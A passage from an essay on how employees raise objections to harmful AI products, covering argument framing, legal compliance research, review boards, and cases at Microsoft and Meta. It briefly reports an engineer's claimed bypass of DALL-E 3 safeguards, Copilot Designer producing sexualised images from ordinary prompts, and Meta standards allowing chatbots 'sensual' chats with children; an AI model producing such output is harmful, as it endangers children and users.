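| Business | "Customers will leave when they find out, and a later repair will cost more." | Whoever is responsible for sales or the budget | A higher estimate of what the delay would cost |
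| Legal | "This result may breach the discrimination rule. May we release the product?" | The lawyer whose written approval the launch requires | A signed approval or refusal |

The result in the last row depends on the approval rule. At a company without one, the lawyer would only advise the product manager, who could weigh the legal argument against the launch date like any other business argument. The tester also needs a law that covers the harm, and for many harms there isn't one.

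A tester who wins at the legal stage may still have to agree on the length of the delay. One of Wang and colleagues' participants used "time-boxes", in which a team postpones its launch by a fixed number of weeks and has to show that it has worked on the problem. Teams accepted this more easily because they knew when the delay would end. But a team can work hard for four weeks and still have software that marks down people who stammer, so the lawyer in the example would do better to tie approval to a new test result.

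### When moral language works better

The best evidence against relying on business and legal arguments comes from research on "issue selling", an employee's attempts to get managers to spend attention and resources on an issue. Earlier research had found that employees thought economic language worked best on management. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) tested that belief in three field surveys and one experiment. It concluded that moral language had the most influence, especially when the employee tied it to the organisation's values or mission. Moral language seemed to work by making managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing. The study found no support for the idea that it inspired managers to do good.

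The University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money* (2019) describes the studies in more detail. One survey asked 141 working adults about times when they had spoken to management about an important social issue. Almost half had done so, and they had most success when they talked about morality and presented the issue as a good fit with the organisation's mission. In another survey, of 88 pairs of employees and managers, the employees reported how they had argued, for example whether they had "made a business case", and the managers rated how persuasive the employee had been and whether the organisation had responded. Moral language tied to the mission again did best. Economic language and moral language on its own were less effective. Mayer warned that a moral argument with no link to the company's values might backfire by drawing attention to how little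 the issue has to do with the company's main business.

In the experiment, however, the business framing did better than the moral one. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine supervising employees at a manufacturing company, one of whom had proposed a green technology, and gave them business and moral arguments for it. Mayer suggested that participants may have answered according to how they believed managers ought to decide. The abstract nevertheless counts the experiment as support for the paper's hypothesis. The two accounts are compatible if moral language did worse when used alone but did well when combined with the company's values.

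The survey of pairs is stronger evidence than most in this field because someone other than the employee judged the result. But employees choose their words to suit their managers. Someone whose manager already cares about the environment is more likely both to use moral language and to succeed, so the survey may overstate how much the language helps. The experiment avoids that problem, though its participants had no budget to protect and weren't dealing with a real employee.

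The issues in these studies also differ from those raised in most objections to AI products. Employees were asking managers to support something good, such as environmental protection or wider health care. A manager can agree to that and still meet every deadline. Someone who objects to a launch asks the manager to give up something the company has already planned, which often makes the manager's own targets harder to meet. Guilt may not be enough to persuade a manager to do that, and none of these studies tested whether it is.

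Still, some evidence suggests that the finding carries over to AI. One of Wang and colleagues' participants found that appealing to people's morals often worked. The same participant would cite a chief executive's letter about "rigor and quality" and present responsible AI as an example of both. Another could raise the subject more easily after the company made attention to users one of its official values. These employees had found the kind of link to the mission that Mayer and colleagues recommend.

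The choice of argument therefore depends on how much freedom the listener has. A moral argument tied to one of the company's public promises is well suited to a manager who can approve a delay and might want to. The tester in the invented case could say that the company sells its software as a fair way to hire and that this version is unfair to people who stammer. If the manager has already decided to launch, the tester needs a rule and someone with the power to apply it.

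### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry after months of criticism, including protests by Microsoft staff. The protesters objected largely on ethical grounds, but the company acted on its terms of service, so a rule appears at first to have worked where a moral appeal had failed.

The rule was not new, however. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) described its relationship with the ministry as a standard commercial one. It said the ministry, like every customer, was bound by its terms of service, acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct, which required practices such as human oversight and access controls. Microsoft continued to provide the services after the statement.

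On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*, the newspaper said that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, had a separate, customised area within Azure, and that the system captured millions of mobile calls a day. Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to that unit. Microsoft said nobody had told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, what kind of data the unit planned to store.

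Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a review and said publicly that its standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith used all three kinds of argument. He called privacy a fundamental right, mentioned the "business value" of customers' trust, and explained the decision itself as a way to ensure compliance with the terms of service.

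The case meets some of the conditions for a successful legal argument. The ban on mass surveillance was reasonably specific, and Microsoft's leaders had the power to switch the services off. There was also a written record, since the review examined the company's financial statements, internal documents and messages. But Smith did not mention a regulator or a court in his message. Microsoft was enforcing its own contract against a customer, and it could have chosen not to.

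Press exposure explains the timing better than the rule does. The terms already applied in May, but Microsoft acted only after *The Guardian* published detailed allegations. Smith thanked the newspaper and said that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access, because it does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation. Bad press was also the only motive that all of Wang and colleagues' participants named. On this view, publicity made the decision necessary and Microsoft used its terms of service to justify it. Citing the terms allowed the company to act without taking a position on the war, and Smith reminded staff that Microsoft "is not a government or a country".

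The rule does help explain how far Microsoft went. The protesters opposed much more of its work with the Israeli military than the alleged surveillance, but Microsoft disabled services linked to that surveillance and said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. It withdrew services for roughly the uses its terms prohibited. If it had wanted only to quiet its critics, it might have offered them more, or something more symbolic. Publicity probably forced Microsoft to make a decision, and the contract then determined how far that decision went, although a single case cannot settle the question.

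The influence of the staff protests is harder to judge. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reports that protesters occupied Smith's office in late August. The review had already begun by then, so the occupation cannot have caused it, but it may have affected the outcome. Smith told employees that he knew many of them cared about the subject, and he had discussed it at a staff meeting. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance* refers to a dozen employees who had been dismissed or arrested after protests. Someone also leaked internal documents. If that person was an employee with a moral objection, then the press exposure came partly from the ethical argument.

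Microsoft finished its review in June 2026. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* reports that the company promised stricter checks before it signs contracts related to national security, periodic reviews of whether customers follow its acceptable use policy, and more ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously. The checks before signing could matter most to a future objector, because Microsoft's privacy commitments make a breach difficult to detect once a customer has stored its files. An employee can ask what the customer intends to store before the contract is signed, and the company can refuse to sign without an answer.

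## What is lost when an objection becomes a legal matter

The tester in the invented example had a good reason to go to the lawyer, who could stop the launch. But the tester was worried about applicants who stammer, wherever they live, while the lawyer had to decide whether the software broke discrimination law in the countries where the company sold it. Applicants in countries with no such law dropped out of the discussion, although the software treated them just as badly.

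The tester was concerned about harm to applicants, but the lawyer also has to consider whether someone could sue the company. This allows remedies that protect the company without helping every applicant. Retraining the model would help the applicants and protect the company. A notice offering a written interview to anyone who asks might also protect the company, at almost no cost, but it wouldn't help applicants who miss the notice or would rather not tell an employer that they stammer. If the lawyer accepts the notice, the product ships on time and the model still marks those applicants down. A company can reframe an objection in this way without anyone acting in bad faith.

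### Discrimination complaints at ten employers

The best-known evidence on this kind of translation predates the AI industry. For *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (1991), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed the people who dealt with discrimination complaints at ten large employers in the American Midwest, including a bank, two hospitals, a college and a bottling company. Each had handled at least five complaints for that employer. The published version is *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993).

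American courts had two main tests for discrimination. One was disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. The other was disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice harms one group more without a business need for it. None of the ten complaint handlers used either test. They read the law as a general requirement to be fair, which most of them understood as consistent treatment and an impartial hearing. Only three said that fairness meant consistency with the law.

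Complaint handlers often told employees who alleged discrimination that their problem was something else. In one case of alleged sexual harassment, the handler decided that harassment "had nothing to do with it" because the man put everybody down, and brought in a psychologist to help the group work as a team. Another complaint came from a disabled employee who had asked for an adjustment at work and received no timely response. The handler concluded that management assigned work badly to everyone and that this employee was just an extreme example. Handlers also attributed many complaints to personality clashes, which they often resolved by moving the employee elsewhere in the company.

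The remedies followed from these diagnoses. None of the employers paid compensation. One closed about three-quarters of its cases with an apology, sometimes adding a warning. Most employers kept the outcome quiet. When one company dismissed a man for sexual harassment, it told his colleagues only that he no longer worked there. The handler reasonably wanted to protect the man's privacy, but his colleagues didn't learn what the company would refuse to tolerate. A court judgment would have been public, and the next complainant could have cited it.

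Edelman and colleagues did not conclude that the employees had fared badly. Six of the handlers usually finished a case within two weeks. Handlers could also fix problems that broke no law, and two of them said that, if anything, they made the employer prove its case. Suing was unattractive, since employees won only 21% of the job discrimination cases in federal district courts between 1978 and 1985. An employee who wanted a bad situation to stop might sensibly have preferred to complain internally. The main losers were other people with the same problem, who got no precedent and often never heard about the case.

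The handlers were describing their own work and had reason to make it look good. Nobody independently checked which complaints involved real discrimination, so the interviews cannot show how often a handler mistook discrimination for bad management. They do show that a company can resolve a complaint to the complainant's satisfaction without deciding whether the complainant was right.

This is probably worse for objections about AI products. The employees in the Midwest were complaining about their own treatment, so they could at least say that a remedy had failed. When a tester objects on behalf of job applicants, the tester is usually the only person at the company who will notice that the applicants got no remedy.

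### How a procedure comes to count as compliance

Lauren Edelman later argued that internal procedures can change the law. She called this process legal endogeneity, because the law takes part of its meaning from the organisations it regulates.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but left open what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with visible measures, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Lawyers reassured clients that these measures would protect them, other employers copied the measures, and in time people came to associate them with well-run companies. When an employee sued, the employer's lawyers offered its grievance procedure as evidence of fairness. Judges began to accept such evidence without asking whether the procedure worked, and their opinions gave other employers a reason to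 set up similar procedures. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) named three conditions that favour this process: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who tell companies what the law means.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory's claims about courts on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly took the mere presence of a policy or procedure to mean that the employer had not discriminated.

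Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to find out who won. They counted a judge as having "deferred" to a procedure if the judge treated it as evidence of fairness without examining it, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate. In one case they describe, from 2000, a harassment policy told employees to report to their immediate supervisor, but the supervisor was the man the employee accused. The policy also didn't promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects and still ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

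For each procedure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds, after allowing for the type of case, the judge's politics and other factors. An even chance of winning would drop to about one in four. Deference hurt the employee almost as much as a judge examining the procedure and finding it sound. It also became more common, appearing in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999.

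Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that some judges decided for the employer first and mentioned the procedure afterwards. But the link between mentioning a procedure and ruling for the employer was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held for rulings on whether to end a case before trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. Both results make a deliberate pretext less likely.

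No comparable count exists for AI law, which has produced few judgments so far. If courts come to treat a bias review or a risk assessment as proof of care, an employee who writes that the bias review misses most of the bias will be criticising a document the company may need in court. The legal department will then have a reason to want the criticism kept quiet, even if it would also like a better review.

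Legal duties can still be useful under this theory. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that employers increased the number of women and minority managers when they had to meet stated goals for hiring or promoting women and minorities and answer for the results, whereas diversity training did little. Deng and colleagues similarly ask regulators of AI to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. A law that requires a company to measure and reduce an error rate helps an objector more than one that requires it to have a policy on error rates.

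### Privacy officers and engineers

Research on privacy comes closer to AI, and it has produced two very different pictures of what law does inside technology companies.

Ari Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, spoke to engineers and lawyers about privacy in product design. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) reports that privacy hardly came into many engineers' work. In *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, he recalled people telling him that privacy was important but "that's not my job". They said they had thousands of things to do in the next few weeks and that other people handled privacy.

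Ari Waldman spent nearly four years on interviews, surveys and field observation for his book *Industry Unbound*. The companies he studied carried out privacy impact assessments, which are meant to identify what a new product could do to the people whose data it uses. He told the blog TeachPrivacy that at two companies the assessment had shrunk to a small chart on the engineers' desks. One told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box, to indicate that their work posed no privacy risk. The lawyers and privacy staff who had written the chart said they had to make things easy for engineers who did not understand privacy.

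An engineer concerned about location tracking could not easily raise it on that chart, because ticking "no" would be false and ticking "yes" would mean departing from an instruction that everyone else followed. According to a review of the book in the law journal Jotwell, many of the privacy staff were well-meaning and well trained, but their companies used their work to support data collection and came to treat privacy law as a matter of compliance. In *Designing Data-Extractive Technologies*, a chapter of the book, Waldman (2021) argues that this drew in even employees who thought of themselves as privacy advocates.

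*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, by Bamberger and Mulligan, reached a more hopeful conclusion some years earlier. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. American privacy law looked weak and incomplete on paper. But the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, had become an active privacy regulator, and companies also faced pressure from advocates, the press and the market. The privacy officers increasingly talked about whether a product would violate customers' expectations, while the older debate had mostly been about notices and consent forms.

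The book *Privacy on the Ground* later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. It found the strongest corporate practices in the United States and Germany, where the rules were more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain had more detailed rules and leaned towards compliance processes.

This seems to contradict Edelman, who blamed ambiguity for symbolic compliance. The likely explanation is that ambiguity helps whoever decides what the law means. Edelman and colleagues described discrimination law as ambiguous, focused on procedure and weakly enforced, so employers could decide what it meant. When a regulator is active, a company cannot be sure its own reading will hold, so it needs someone who can predict the regulator's objections. That person can challenge a product even if it breaks no written rule. A detailed rulebook makes such a person less necessary, because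 anyone can check a product against it.

But Waldman's companies were subject to the same FTC, so enforcement cannot be the whole explanation. The two projects also looked at different people. Bamberger and Mulligan started with admired officers at the top, whereas Waldman asked the people who wrote the code. They also interviewed engineers, as they told the privacy scholar Solove, but at those same officers' firms. Waldman presented his work as building on theirs. He told Pfeifle, in *PLSC winner in some companies no one really cared*, that privacy needed buy-in from the engineers who create the products. Both accounts could be true of a single company, where the privacy officer has the chief executive's attention and engineers tick "no". Companies may also have learned over the years how to satisfy the regulator on paper, though neither project followed the same firms long enough to show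 it.

It therefore helps an objector to know what the regulator examines. If the regulator examines what products do to people, the objector can use the threat of an investigation to argue for a design change, but if it examines files, the company will produce good files. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman, likewise argues that turning legal duties into management practice is not always harmful.

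### Harms that no rule covers

A company that organises its work on harm around legal risk tends to assign staff to the harms that lawmakers have noticed. Karen Hao described such a case in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (MIT Technology Review, 2021). Facebook's Responsible AI team, led by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, concentrated on bias in algorithms. Its remit did not include misinformation or polarisation, which critics considered among the worst effects of Facebook's ranking systems.

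Hao's explanation was that work on bias helped the company avoid proposed regulation that might have slowed its growth. Bias did carry legal risk. In March 2019 the US housing department charged Facebook with allowing advertisers to discriminate in housing ads. By contrast, no American law made it illegal to rank a false but popular post above a true one.

Facebook executives replied that other teams worked on misinformation, so judging the company by one team's remit was misleading. That is a reasonable point about staffing, and bias did deserve a team. But a former researcher told Hao that the company's policy staff took fairness to mean that a misinformation filter should not affect conservatives more than liberals. On those grounds, they blocked a medical misinformation detector that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. If that account is right, the policy staff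 used bias, a harm with official standing, as a reason not to deal with misinformation, which lacked that standing.

Harms that no law covers are likely to be common in AI, because products change faster than statutes. An employee who has learned that only legal arguments work may not report these harms. Companies can reduce this loss by assigning someone to receive concerns that fit no legal category. Otherwise, the review of a concern will often end when a lawyer correctly concludes that no rule applies.

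### When lawful becomes good enough

Even where a rule exists, it usually sets only a minimum. A legal review determines whether a team may release a product, but a busy team can take that permission as advice to release it. If lawyers had answered the geofence objection with a consent screen, the engineer could still have argued that it was wrong to follow people home. But he would have seemed to be reopening a settled matter, and his manager could have replied that legal had signed off.

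Some people separate what is ethical from what is legal. Two of the complaint handlers in the Midwest called the law a minimal standard and said they wanted to treat employees ethically whether or not a statute required it. The financial company in Wang and colleagues' study did something similar when it went beyond its legal duties, although it partly expected the law to catch up. None of this research measures how often legal approval ends an ethical discussion, so the size of the loss is unknown.

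A lawyer can fairly easily keep the original objection from being lost by writing down what the review covered: "The consent screen meets the requirements of privacy law. I was not asked whether we should track people outside working hours." The manager then has to answer the second point or leave it visibly unanswered.

### What lawyers keep off the record

The written record that helps an objector also gives lawyers a reason to want less in writing, or to keep it confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if their purpose is legal advice. When an employee writes to a company lawyer about company business, the client is the company, not the employee, so the company decides whether to disclose the exchange. The other side in a lawsuit can still obtain the underlying facts, but it has to know what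 to ask for.

A good argument for privilege is that managers might stop asking lawyers whether their plans were legal if they feared that every exchange would appear in court. TechNet, an association of technology companies, made this argument after a federal judge ruled in April 2025 that Apple had claimed privilege too broadly, over documents that also contained business advice. "Adding a lawyer's name to a document does not create a privilege," the judge wrote. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Ruling Raises Business Fear of Legal Privileges Eroding* (2025) quotes TechNet's general counsel predicting "blind compliance" by companies that could no longer rely on their own lawyers. Another company lawyer concluded that people "shouldn't put unnecessary things in writing". Narrower privilege could therefore leave an objector with fewer documents to cite.

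In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on documents about Meta's research on children that current and former employees had given to Congress. The employees alleged that Meta had tightened its control of sensitive research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. According to the documents, Meta suggested that researchers could involve lawyers so that privilege would protect their communications, and that they write about findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal" or "not compliant". Meta said that the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It also said that its virtual reality division had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

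A month later, the judge in Washington, D.C.'s lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers found that the company's lawyers had advised employees to block or change research to limit its liability. She ordered Meta to disclose documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to further a crime or fraud. Meta called the exchanges routine and appropriate, and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

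Lawyers usually improve a memo when they cut a researcher's claim that something is illegal and keep the figures, because researchers are seldom qualified to make that claim. But information is lost when the edit makes the finding itself vaguer. If "Several children under 13 told us that strangers had approached them" becomes "some participants reported mixed social experiences," a manager no longer has anything to act on. The researcher can then reasonably ask the lawyer to leave the numbers and the description of the harm as they were.

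Lawyers can also become involved because of how an employee raised an objection. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, believed in late 2023 that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI. In December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He said in a letter to US lawmakers the following month that Microsoft's legal department had contacted his manager and demanded that Jones delete the post. He deleted it, and said the department never explained why, despite his repeated requests.

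Microsoft had a legitimate interest in the post, since publicity about a security weakness can help people exploit it. Both companies also said they had looked into Jones's report and that the technique did not bypass their safety filters, and they may well have been right. But Jones had a wider concern, which he raised with the FTC and Microsoft's board in March 2024. He wrote that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, could produce sexualised pictures of women from a prompt as ordinary as "car accident", with no need to bypass the filters. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product from public use until it had better safeguards.

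Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had robust internal channels for reporting them. Within days of CNBC's coverage of the employee's letters, the company blocked several of the prompts he had criticised but did not withdraw the product. Its first answers had dealt with a post and a technique, and the public learned of a change to the product only after a journalist asked about the pictures.

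### When a penalty becomes a price

The invented company launched on time because it treated the fine as a cost. If there had been no risk of a fine, its managers might have talked about the applicants. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick tested whether a weak penalty can make people behave worse than no penalty.

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies in which participants played managers in a polluting industry whose members had agreed to cut emissions. Keeping to the agreement cost money, and each firm could gain by leaving the effort to the others. Some participants learned that inspectors might catch and fine firms that broke it, but the chance of inspection and the fine were both small. In the first two studies, these participants cooperated less than those who faced no inspections or fines.

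The second study also asked what kind of decision people thought they were making. Those who faced a weak penalty were more likely to see it as a business decision, while those who faced none were more likely to see it as an ethical one. The third study supported a two-step model in which the existence of a penalty first affects which kind of decision people think they face. If they see it as a business decision, they weigh the size and likelihood of the fine, and the profit outweighs a small fine. If they see it as an ethical decision, the strength of the penalty matters much less.

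Other experiments make the first step plausible. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) reviews several in which a business setting reduced cooperation although the payoffs stayed the same. In one, participants read news items about either entrepreneurial or cooperative business strategies and then played a game in which they could contribute to a common good. Those who read about entrepreneurial strategies cooperated in 39% of trials, compared with 75% for those who read about cooperative ones. These were short tasks with little at stake, whereas real managers are in a business setting all day. A fine might therefore change managers' thinking less than it changed that of experimental participants, because managers may have been thinking less in ethical terms to begin with.

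A larger and more recent experiment suggests otherwise. Kim (2023), in *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad*, told a representative sample of more than 2,300 Americans about a fictitious pollutant called malzene. Participants who learned that the government regulated it through market-based instruments that put a price on pollution did not find the pollution less morally troubling than other participants did. But they were judging pollution as members of the public, not deciding whether their own factory should pollute. People making that decision may still think polluting is wrong but do it once they know the price.

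An employee who cites a fine should be careful with the figure. A manager who hears "the expected penalty is $1 million" may compare it with the cost of the delay. A large penalty can still support the objection after that comparison, but citing a small one may do the employee more harm than good. In that case, the employee might do better to say only that the software breaks the law and whom it hurts.

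## Sending the objection through reviews, checklists and boards

Whatever argument an employee chooses, a large company will often ask them to raise it in a review. A typical review has five steps. The product team describes its plans and the possible harms on an intake form. Someone gives the product a risk rating, which determines how closely reviewers will look at it. The reviewers meet. They then give the team a list of mitigations, or changes that should reduce the harm. Finally, one or more people approve the release.

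Suppose the invented company that sells interview software had a review like this instead of needing a lawyer's approval. The tester would report that the software gives lower scores to people who stammer, and a few weeks later the company might release it unchanged with every form complete. Nobody would have had to reject the finding, because any of the five steps could have weakened it.

### The form and the risk rating

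A form is useful only if people fill it in honestly and in time. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, researchers sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions at one organisation in 2023 and interviewed five of its staff. The governance team supplied templates, training and personal coaching. Even so, a data scientist using a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own task. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her. Another team filled them in after the fact, only to show clients that it had complied.

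A template that a team completes after the design is finished cannot influence the design, but a client who reads it cannot easily tell when it was completed. The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings. Still, they watched people at work, which few studies in this field have done.

The form can also be too narrow. The researchers suspected that news coverage had taught practitioners to associate responsible AI with race and gender, and so to overlook privacy, safety and bias against other groups. If the interview company's form asked only about race and sex, the tester would have no obvious place to report a finding about stammering. Open-ended forms, on the other hand, can leave the scope of the review to the person under review. For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 users of the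 Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions published by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. Users often picked the questions they considered relevant. One who worked with environmental data set aside everything about personal privacy, which may have been sensible.

The rating matters because reviewers have limited time. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profits. One who worked in finance said a low-risk model might be approved almost instantly, while a complex one took two weeks to a month. Spending more time on riskier products is reasonable, but if the product team chooses the rating, people with a launch date to meet decide how much scrutiny their product gets.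 The engineers whom Waldman's interviewees told to "just check 'no'" were in effect rating their own products as harmless.

Some companies avoid this by having their legal and policy staff identify the high-risk products. The product team then no longer sets the rating, but a harm that no law covers may be rated low. The tester should therefore find out who set the rating and ask that person whether the new result changes it.

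### Stories about a team's own product

The researchers who watched teams ignore the templates also built a tool to make people take the templates more seriously. It uses a language model to write short stories about harm that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one, a building's maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and puts off repairing it, until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours. The tool looks for people whom developers tend to forget, rewrites predictable stories to make them more surprising, and selects the most severe. The researchers called the results "sticky stories".

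They tested the tool on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already committed to responsible AI. Each assessed a project of their own by filling in two sections of an assessment modelled on Microsoft's template. Everyone did the first section without stories. For the second, one group read plain stories that the model had written from a simple prompt, and the other read sticky ones.

The group with plain stories spent an average of 7.5 minutes on the first section and 8.3 on the second. The group with sticky stories went from 5.4 minutes to 16.6 and added an average of 1.4 new categories of harm in the second section, compared with 0.3 in the other group. One participant had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to code generation and listed no harms in the first section, but after reading the stories accepted that the system might serve people badly if their code was not in English.

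Because everyone saw the stories in the second task, some of the improvement over the first may have come from practice. The comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable, and it showed a large difference. But participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more careful than they would be when busy. The tool also favoured severe harms, and its stories were somewhat less relevant to the product than the plain ones, so a team that relied on it might neglect common but duller problems.

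It is unclear whether any products changed. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter checks on training data, but nobody verified these accounts, and participants who had made changes had more reason to reply. The stories seem to be a good way to get more honest answers on the form, but someone still has to act on those answers.

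### Reviews that took hold without changing products

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examined separately whether ethics practices had become established and whether they had changed products. It was based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years.

Companies had adopted many of the practices. At the more mature companies, products passed several checkpoints before release, and particular people were responsible for approving each stage. One participant called the responsible-AI review "just another thing that teams have to go through", like the reviews for privacy and security. Some companies had built fairness measures into their software for testing changes, so engineers saw them next to the business figures.

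The effect on products was much weaker. When the researchers asked what product teams had decided, participants often admitted they did not know. They had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, which was more likely to cause delays. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests because people might misuse the feature. The product team considered the feature a selling point and kept it, though it accepted the ethics team's advice on other parts of the system.

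Reviews also came too late. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures joined a major launch three months before release and was told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The same scientist described a product team that did not give the ethics staff access to a version matching what users would get, so the staff had to write their own scripts to collect the product's output. Another participant said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Under these conditions, reviewers can discuss only what they have managed to find and ask only for changes that fit the remaining time, which might already be too short to retrain the interview software.

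Ethics staff did not always want more power. The scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should make the final decision because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several others saw their job as supplying accurate information. This division of labour is defensible because reviewers who never have to deliver a product may ask for too much. But it works badly if the product manager's targets include the launch date but not harm.

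### Mitigations that nobody checks

Reviewers commonly divide the problems they find into those the team must fix before release and those that can wait, since few products would launch if every problem had to be fixed first. But teams told to fix something later already have goals for the next few weeks or months, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that longer-term ethics work tended to be postponed repeatedly.

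Teams under pressure also prefer quick fixes that leave the cause in place. Before public demonstrations of new products, one company introduced a blocklist of content for its systems to filter out. The blocklist broke other systems at the company. The applied scientist thought that product teams would choose such fixes "9 times out of 10" if responsible-AI staff were not involved. Participants at different companies said that some faults that dominated news coverage after generative AI launches were already known internally, but nobody had prioritized fixing them.

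Follow-up was weak among users of the Data Ethics Canvas too. People who ran workshops with it often did not know whether anyone had acted on the results, and Worth and colleagues found no formal evaluation of whether the tool had led to change. One user said the tool identifies a potential risk but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". These admissions are more convincing because most of the 22 interviewees were enthusiasts and seven worked for the institute that publishes the Canvas.

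For the interview software, the mitigation list might say "improve scoring for atypical speech in a later version". The company could repeat that line for years. It would be a firmer commitment with a date, the name of the person responsible, and a requirement to repeat the test that found the fault. One finance board, described to Hadley and colleagues, judged its success partly by how many findings were past their deadline. Counting overdue findings makes unfinished mitigations visible, but a team can still close a finding without solving the problem unless someone checks.

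### Who signs, and Meta's chatbot guidelines

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, conducted mostly before companies had formal reviews of this kind. Responsibility was often unclear, and one interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Whose job is this?" Adding approvers to solve this problem can recreate it, because if six departments sign a document, each may assume that another has examined the difficult part.

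*Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story carried by Global News in August 2025, describes an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI products. The standards allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

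Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the examples involving children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman said they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. He said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had pointed out.

Several departments approved the document with the passages about children in it. It is not public whether any reviewer objected, or how many of them read those passages. If the passages were a mistake, as Meta says, the departments did not catch it. But the standards also prohibited chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote them had evidently thought about where to draw a line, and a mistake seems less likely.

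One plausible explanation is that each department considered only the questions in its own field. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the law on material generated by chatbots was unsettled, but that "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question". A lawyer who found no clear prohibition could have approved the standards in good faith, and colleagues could have taken the signature as more than a legal judgment. The chief ethicist's approval is harder to explain this way.

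To reduce this risk in a document like Meta's, a company could make one named person responsible for the rules on children and have that person sign to confirm they have read them. An objector would then know whom to ask. A chief executive could still override the reviewers. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors* reported in January 2026 that New Mexico's attorney general accuses Mark Zuckerberg of doing so over chatbots for minors. Meta denies the allegation.

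### What a process does for an objector

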